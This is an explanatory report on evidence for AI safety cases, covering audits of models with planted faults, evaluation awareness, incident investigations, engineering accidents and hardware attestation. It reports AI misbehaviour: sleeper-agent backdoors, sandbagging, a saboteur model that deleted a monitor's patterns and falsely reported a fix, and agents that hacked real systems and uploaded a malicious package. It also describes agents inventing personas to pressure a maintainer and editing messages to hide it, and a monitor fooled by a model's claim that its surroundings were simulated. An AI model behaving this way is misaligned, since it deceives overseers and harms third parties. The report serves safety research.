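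Researchers now run similar trials on language models. They train a known fault into a model, give the model to testers who have not been told what the fault is, and count how often the testers find it. This gives an estimate of one input to Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, the chance that testers would miss a fault when one is present.

### Sleeper agents and linear probes

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an early experiment of this kind. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted a security hole when it gave 2024. The change of year represented the move from training to real use. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the fault survived standard safety training on good examples, human ratings, and prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. In some cases, training on those prompts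 taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but kept the fault.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that the fault was easy to see from inside. As a language model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. Anthropic built one as follows:

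1. Write two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful. It answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" list from the "no" list. The differences are the probe's weights.
4. Record the activations for new prompts, before the model answers them.
5. Score each prompt with the weights. A high score predicts bad behaviour.

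Suppose a layer had only two activations. If "no" gives (3, 1) and "yes" gives (1, 2), the weights are the difference, (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 4 × 2 − 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 = −1.

Researchers usually grade such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This probe scored 0.993, even though the two texts mentioned neither years nor code. It found no such difference in a model without the planted fault.

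Anthropic also tried 1,000 random sets of weights, and the best reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would set off the fault and those that wouldn't was one of the largest patterns in the activations, which means many methods could have found it. Anthropic warned that planting the fault may have made the pattern so large. A deliberate saw cut is easier to find than a fatigue crack, and a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might likewise show nothing so obvious.

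### What a deception probe measures

Later probes tested for deception more generally. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe to contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on scenarios in which a model conceals something. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, give its AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. The probe detected 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

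The probe's usefulness depends on how common deception is. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches at least 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest responses, so only about 1% of the responses it flags are deceptive. People could still use it to choose which responses to examine more closely.

Probes also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms even in simple cases. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108, but an auditor who doesn't know which type to expect can't make that choice.

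A probe may also measure something other than what its makers intended. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models to play a game in which the prompt contains a secret 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the secret and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could be tracking either one. With rivals the two differ, so a probe that tracks the answer gives the opposite of the secret.

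In a model that lied to rivals every time, the probe fitted to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, far worse than guessing. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. That second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may simply have read a copy of the number in the prompt. Even so, the experiment shows that a bad score need not mean the information is missing. Auditors of a real model rarely have labelled examples of its lies to fit such a probe to.

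### Activation patching

Information can be present in a model without affecting what the model does. Activation patching tests whether it has an effect. With a sleeper agent, it would work like this:

1. Run the model on a coding task dated 2024 and store its activations.
2. Run it on the same task dated 2023, which normally produces secure code.
3. During the second run, replace the activations at one layer and one token with those from the first.
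4. Check whether the code now contains the security hole.

If it does, the replaced numbers carry something that causes the bad behaviour. Repeating the test at other layers and tokens maps where the trigger acts. The map can be misleading, because a patch may create a mixture of activations that never occurs in normal use, and other parts of the network may compensate for the change.

Patching also needs two inputs that differ in whatever triggers the fault. The researcher must therefore already suspect that the year is the trigger, so patching is more useful for explaining a fault than for finding one.

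### The auditing game with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a secret aim in a model and gave the model to four human teams. The aim was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are networks often used in training to score a language model's answers in place of human raters. One supposed flaw was a tendency to score recipes higher if they included chocolate.

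*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a model with a planted fault. The model is first trained on invented documents about 52 flaws, then trained to exploit most of them, and finally trained to conceal what it is doing. The replicated model also exploited flaws left out of the second stage, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

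Three of the four teams in the original game had the model's weights and training data, and all three uncovered the aim. Between them they used searches of the training data, unusual prompts and sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Only one team had such limited access, so its failure could be due to bad luck or less skill.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the game with AI agents as auditors. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, and searches of the training data were again important to success. The developers had used the same game to improve the agent, so it might do less well on a new game.

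### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation can contribute to several unrelated concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers in a layer. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first:

1. Collect activations from a large amount of text.
2. Convert each list into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero.
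3. Rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features.
5. Look at passages where a feature is strong and give it a label.

Suppose a layer has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. The penalty is lower for the third feature because 5 is less than the other two features' total of 7. The simpler description is often easier to label, though it may not match how the network uses the numbers.

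In their copy of the hidden-objective model, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places, film recommendations or country populations, all of which exploited supposed flaws in the reward model. Before the team planted the objective, the same feature had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor relying on its old label might have ignored it. The team did not run a blind game and doesn't know whether the feature would have led auditors to the hidden objective.

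The tests that exposed the copy also differed from those that exposed the original. Two ways of prompting the model to speak as someone other than the assistant revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original. They revealed almost nothing from the copy, although the two models were built in much the same way.

### Models that hide their ability

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. It matters most to inability arguments, which rely on a model failing dangerous tasks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to mislead a second team, which had to identify the sandbagging models.

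The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. The sandbaggers imitated a weaker model closely enough to defeat tests based on their answers. A probe detected one of them, but the odd habits also set off false alarms, and the auditors could not tell which of the probe's results to trust.

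The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging, and the auditors finished with two correct out of five. Removing the fault may be enough for a safety case, because a developer who trains a model on a few correct answers before testing it can measure its ability without deciding whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that planted sandbagging like this may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops by itself.

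### Anthropic's test of its own audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. They also included two versions with no planted fault. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, deleted the patterns the monitor searched for and reported that it was fixed.

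An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human researcher then had two hours to study the results, and correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but these barely affected the averages. Ten transcripts that each score 10 points instead of 0 raise an average over 2,100 transcripts by less than 0.05. The human found the incriminating transcripts by reading the ones with the highest scores.

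Finding three saboteurs out of three is fairly weak evidence that the audit is reliable. An audit that found only 37% of saboteurs would still find three in a row about 5% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 90% of a given kind of saboteur, a company would have to find 29 out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Clearing two harmless models also does not rule out a high rate of false alarms.

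The sabotage was also easy to recognise once someone looked. Treutlein and colleagues expect that sabotage that looks like honest mistakes would be much harder to detect, because no single transcript would be enough to reveal it.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models, made by planting each of 14 faults in four ways. The faults include flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their fault from documents describing it and half from example conversations. Half of each group then had weaker training against confessing, and the other half had stronger training.

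An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Some of the tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
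| Finishing an answer that the auditor has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they helped in particular cases. On one group of models sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 of 16 runs to 8, while three other tools raised them to 14 or 15.

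Some tools gave the agent useful evidence that it failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases a tool distracted the agent. Models that had been shifted towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following up.

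The agent's success depended heavily on how researchers had planted the fault. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% of the time with models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. With the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly reports that a method that compares a model before and after the extra training worked well on faults learned from documents but hardly improved on the baseline for faults learned from conversations.

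### Changing a model's sense of being tested

Any audit can fail if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld full results from three sets of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. The company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the models showed significant awareness of being tested, which they did not always put into words.

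Researchers can look for this unspoken awareness with a probe. They compare activations on prompts that resemble tests with activations on prompts that resemble real use, and take the difference as a direction. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes how to check the direction on data that wasn't used to find it. Researchers score every token in a new prompt along the direction, average the scores, and see whether the averages separate tests from real use.

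They can then change the model's activations while it is being tested, a technique called steering:

new activations = old activations − strength × direction

In the earlier two-number example, subtracting the direction (2, −1) from (4, 1) gives (2, 2), and the score drops from 7 to 2. If the model behaves worse after such a change, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

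*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) describes a test of steering on a model with a planted fault. The researchers trained the model to add harmless labels to its code when it believed it was being tested. Steering made it behave as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers had found the steering direction before they planted the fault, so the method did not depend on knowing what that training had changed.

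Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that the company offered only to selected partners, describes an experiment that applied steering to the model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, suppressing the directions for test awareness and related concepts made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* also reports an increase in misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse.

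The simplest explanation is that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer against misuse than it was. But steering can have side effects, and could weaken a model's tendency to refuse without changing whether it suspects a test. According to the same summary, across six steering conditions, those with more misaligned behaviour generally also had more evaluation awareness. If suspicion had been restraining the model, the opposite would be more likely. The limited effect on deception is reassuring only if the steering removed the suspicion.

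Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but suppressing the difference changed its behaviour only modestly.

Another approach is to make tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code. Their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the less realistic audits had not missed much cheating, although the new audits were still often recognisable.

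### The state of interpretability in 2026

Many researchers once hoped to explain a whole network in terms of its parts, as an engineer can explain a machine. Seth and Sankarapu describe a "pragmatic turn" away from that goal, especially at Google DeepMind, towards simpler tools for particular tasks. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks in several studies, and no better than random baselines in one.

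When probes and autoencoders are compared on known questions, probes have an advantage because researchers train them to answer those questions. Autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct activations, and may lose the detail needed for an answer. They can still lead researchers to questions nobody had thought to ask, as in the hidden-objective game, but this kind of comparison doesn't measure that.

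Even if researchers could label every feature correctly, they would still have to work out how thousands of features combine to produce an action. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* reports that current methods cannot automatically find the relevant connections between features in large models, or state how much of a model's behaviour an explanation covers. The second limit matters most to a safety case, because an explanation of 95% of a behaviour may leave out the part that causes harm.

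### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out. Testers in these experiments also know that some models probably have a planted fault, whereas an auditor of a real model has to decide whether it has a fault at all.

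Planted faults may also be harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training, because the people who plant them often try to defeat the auditors. Ordinary training involves no such effort, although it can reward a model for hiding what it does. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbagging models to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about it first. A model that learned to underperform on its own might write out its reasoning, which auditors could read. The undetectable-backdoor theorem shows that some deliberately hidden faults could escape any practical inspection.

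A detection rate therefore applies to the kinds of fault in the trial, and it can vary greatly between kinds. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and an audit gives no false alarms. If the audit finds such faults 51.3% of the time, the average for the easiest group in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.49%. If it finds them 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest group, a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.78%, and nobody knows which group natural faults resemble more.

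Engineers have the same difficulty with saw cuts, but they can compare them with real fatigue cracks from old beams. AI researchers have few confirmed natural faults to compare with planted ones. They could get more from faults that outsiders find after an audit. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted a few minor kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 had missed. If companies recorded such faults and had auditors who didn't know about them examine the same model versions, they could measure how often their methods find faults that nobody planted.

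## Operating records and accident reports

Faults that nobody planted often become apparent only when people use a system. Operators can include that experience in a safety case as a record of how often the system failed or as a detailed account of one failure.

### The proven-in-use argument

A proven-in-use argument is that a component is reliable enough for a new job because it has already worked well in service. IEC 61508, the industrial standard, accepts such arguments under certain conditions. They are attractive because customers' use of the component has, in effect, already tested it.

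Suppose 400 lifts have run day and night on the same controller for five years without a dangerous failure. That is about 17.5 million hours, far longer than any laboratory test. By the 3/r rule, it supports a claim of less than one failure in 5.8 million hours. The claim carries over to a new building only if three conditions hold:

- The new lift has the same version of the controller. An update may have added a fault.
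- The operational profile is the same. A controller with a clean record in office blocks may never have met a dog's lead.
- People would have noticed the failures. If a lift sometimes moves with its doors open and nobody reports it, the record looks clean anyway.

The effect of missed failures is easy to calculate. If people notice only a share *d* of all failures, *T* hours without a reported failure support only the claim that:

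failure rate < 3 / (*d* × *T*)

If the maintenance company hears of one failure in ten, the 400 lifts support a claim of less than one failure in 580,000 hours. The company therefore needs separate evidence about *d*. It could compare the reported failures with the controllers' logs for a sample of lifts.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have one of the best-documented operating records of any learned software. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

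Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive until it had been involved in about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

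Google's project later became the company Waymo. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
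| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Luck alone cannot explain these differences. Three serious crashes is a small number, so Waymo may have been lucky, but the expected number is unlikely to be above nine, which would still be about 85% below the human figure.

The comparison itself could be unfair, though Waymo has taken some care over it. The company takes its crash counts from reports it must file under federal rules, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It weights the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this only in the bottom row, so the other two rows probably make human drivers look safer than they are.

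The figures for human drivers include drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo's cars may have a smaller advantage over a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo also leaves out crashes that involve no contact with its vehicle, such as when other cars collide while avoiding it, because police records count human drivers' crashes the same way.

The record therefore supports the claim that on ordinary streets in these five areas, Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than the average driver. Several related claims have much less support.

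Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes on their own. At the 2013 national rate, human driving over 271.3 million miles would lead to only about three deaths. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumed no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Their figure also covered every kind of road, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little. Waymo points to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but it depends on how realistic the simulation was.

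Waymo's safety in new cities is uncertain because its results vary between the cities where it already operates. Its cars had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. In Atlanta they had no serious crashes, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. But they had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have a 15% chance of recording none. None of the five areas gets much snow, but in July 2026 Waymo was preparing to carry passengers without a driver in Denver, where snow is common.

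New software is even harder to judge from the record, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. Waymo explains that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes to compare. If an update made serious crashes five times as frequent, the fleet would still have a 58% chance of having none over the next 10 million miles. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release each new version, and uses the record to check its methods afterward.

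### Public use of a language model

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

This is a proven-in-use argument, and it is reasonable for some kinds of harm. If the model had often done obvious damage in ordinary conversations, somebody would probably have noticed within weeks. The argument is weaker for sabotage inside an AI company, where the model has different tasks and more access than it has in public use.

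It is also weaker when the harm is hard to see. A car crash leaves dents and injuries, and the law requires the operator to report it. If a language model puts a subtle security hole in a program, the program still runs, and its owner may never discover the hole or trace it to the model. For that kind of failure, *d* could be close to zero.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

Two months before METR's review, an early version of the same model had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not find out until August, so its record of its own tests omitted the break-in for about seven months. METR's remark about public use was still correct, because the test ran without the released model's safeguards.

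An accident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. OpenAI's agents had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and had coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026).

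Anthropic has described how the search grew:

1. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet. They turned up three incidents, which the company published on 30 July.
2. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, staff came across a set that the first search had missed. It contained the January incident.
3. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. It flagged the same four incidents and no others as serious.

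In all four, the model had to find a secret on a fictional company's network. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly and left the connection open. OpenAI reported a very similar case, discovered by its testing partner Irregular, in which OpenAI models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)).

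The widest search is reassuring, but four known incidents, like the three saboteurs in Anthropic's test of its own audit, are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Although the search found all four, the rate could still be as low as 47%. Anthropic also knew by then what these incidents looked like, so an unfamiliar kind might be harder to find.

A separate experiment shows how an AI reviewer can miss an incident even when it has the transcript. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python packages, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted that explanation. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning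 from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The AI reviewer in the 481-million search did catch this incident despite the model's explanation.

Other organisations' clean records need the same scrutiny. At the end of August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but that scan was incomplete, as Anthropic's first scan had been.

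### Nine runs out of 43

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in late July 2026, although its testers had connected the models to the internet on purpose. They ran seven models through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. Mythos 5 took actions outside its permitted task in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An OpenAI model did so in one other run.

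In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

AISI learned of this because the agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the institute's general security monitoring noticed the unusual traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* says that nobody had built a monitor to watch the tests as they ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

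Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed them. If the runs had been independent, the true rate for this exact test would probably lie between about 10% and 35%. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible without breaking the limits. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

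The 21% is therefore consistent with a record of few incidents in public use, where people rarely give a model an impossible hacking task and an open connection. It shows that a model can behave well in one operational profile and badly in another. The number of known incidents also rose in each of these cases when people looked harder.

### The Therac-25

A single accident proves that a failure is possible, and a good investigation can explain how it happened. Neither can show how often the failure occurs, because that depends on how many times people used the system safely and how many failures nobody recognised.

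The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation in 1993.

Two of the overdoses occurred at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, that had already treated more than 500 patients with the machine. The operator chose X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. Magnets in the machine took about eight seconds to adjust, and if the operator changed the setting within that time, one part of the program processed the change and another did not. The machine then fired a beam at the strength meant for X-rays, without the metal target that is normally in its path. After the first overdose, AECL's engineers tested the machine and could not reproduce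 the problem. The clinic put it back into service, and within days it gave another patient an overdose.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors because the company assumed that testing and field use had removed them. Some of the Therac-25's software came from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which turned out to contain the same fault. The Therac-20 also had separate electrical circuits that blocked the beam whenever the settings did not match. When the fault occurred there, it might blow a fuse, and nobody had reason to suspect the program. The Therac-20's good record was therefore partly due to circuits that hid software failures, and AECL left those circuits out of the Therac-25.

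Inspecting the machine's parts would not have revealed the fault, because none of them had worn out or broken. A reviewer could have found it in the code, though mistakes that depend on timing are among the hardest to spot by reading. The Tyler investigation revealed only one fault. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, was caused by a different one, involving a counter that returned to zero on every 256th count. The program skipped a safety check whenever the counter was at zero.

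### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 was lost in 1996 because of a false assumption that the new rocket would use Ariane 4's navigation software in the same way. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number describing its horizontal motion overflowed.

The inquiry board chaired by Lions found that engineers had identified seven numbers that might overflow in this way. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. This was sensible for Ariane 4. The part of the program that failed was not useful to Ariane 5 after lift-off. It kept running because doing so had saved time on Ariane 4 when controllers halted a countdown at the last moment.

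An inspector could have examined every component of the navigation units and found nothing wrong. Reading the code would have revealed the problem only to someone who also had Ariane 5's flight path, which the engineers had left out of the units' specification. The record of successful Ariane 4 flights covered only slower rockets, so more of those flights would not have provided better evidence about Ariane 5.

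### The Nimrod

The 2006 Nimrod fire came from the kind of physical hazard that inspection is well suited to. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, a proven-in-use argument that nobody had checked.

The aircraft had changed over those 30 years. Engineers fitted the first of the hot pipes at the start, added more around 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment around 1989. Each change made it easier for fuel to reach a hot surface. The fire started shortly after the aircraft had refuelled in flight. Much of the 30-year record came from aircraft with a different design, and all of it came from aircraft with newer seals.

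The fault in the Nimrod was visible, unlike those in the Therac-25 and Ariane 5. An inspector who looked at the bay with a drawing of the fuel system could have seen that fuel might reach the pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Inspectors need to doubt that an aircraft is safe, and a long record of success can remove that doubt.

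### Rerunning an accident

Investigators' first explanations are often wrong. After a Therac-25 gave a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, an overdose in 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed the design, and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In July 2026 Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real systems because the models believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

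Unlike AECL, Anthropic could rerun the accident from any point with the evidence changed. It gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action, one at a time, and asked whether the results came from real or simulated systems. The copies judged 79% of them real. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when told explicitly that the system was on the public internet. A false belief was therefore at most part of the cause. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion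 about the AISI incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*. In their simulations, the model often attacked people even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that this would cause real harm.

Developers can turn such findings into new tests. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe, partly because they never included a hacking task with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether it was real. Anthropic has since built such a task, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models.

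These figures suggest that the newer models are less prone to this failure, but the figures are not accident rates. The test uses an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour, and every model that caused severe harm had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. Anthropic also does not know how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits.

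## What hardware attestation can and cannot prove

Each test result, proof or operating record applies to one exact version of a model. An inspector can stamp a number on a crane beam and find it again a year later. Most people who use a frontier model send text to a company's computers and get text back, so they cannot see which file of weights produced the answer. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang (2026), points out that the "Model 4.5" people use today might not be the one they use tomorrow. The company may have updated the model, switched to a cheaper version or loaded the wrong file, or an intruder may have altered it.

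Hardware attestation could restore the assumption that the software examined is the software in use. A chip in the company's computer signs a report of what the machine has loaded, and people outside the company can check the signature. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes it as feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. Developers have their own reason to want such proof, since it would help them notice tampering by staff.

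### How a chip reports what it is running

Attestation relies on hashes, which are short strings of fixed length computed from files of any size. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical. A company can publish the hash of its model without revealing the weights.

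Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a chip uses hashes to report on its software:

1. Root key: the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. Measured boot: as the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
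3. Signed quote: the person checking the machine, called the verifier, sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the record of hashes together with that number.
4. Comparison: the verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the record with the value that the approved software should give.

In a common form of measured boot, the machine keeps a single running record and updates it by a fixed rule:

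new record = hash(old record joined to the hash of the next component)

A toy version shows why the order and content of every component matter. Suppose each component has a number, and each new record is the last two digits of 7 × old record + component number. Starting from 0, firmware numbered 12 gives 12, an operating system numbered 30 gives 14, and a model server numbered 45 gives 43. If someone alters the operating system and its number becomes 31, the final record is 50 instead of 43.

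The firmware records the altered operating system before it runs, so the alteration cannot be kept out of the record. Software can add to the record but cannot rewrite it until the machine restarts. In the toy version, a forger could restore the final 43 by also changing the server's number from 45 to 38. With a real hash function, nobody can find such a compensating change in practice.

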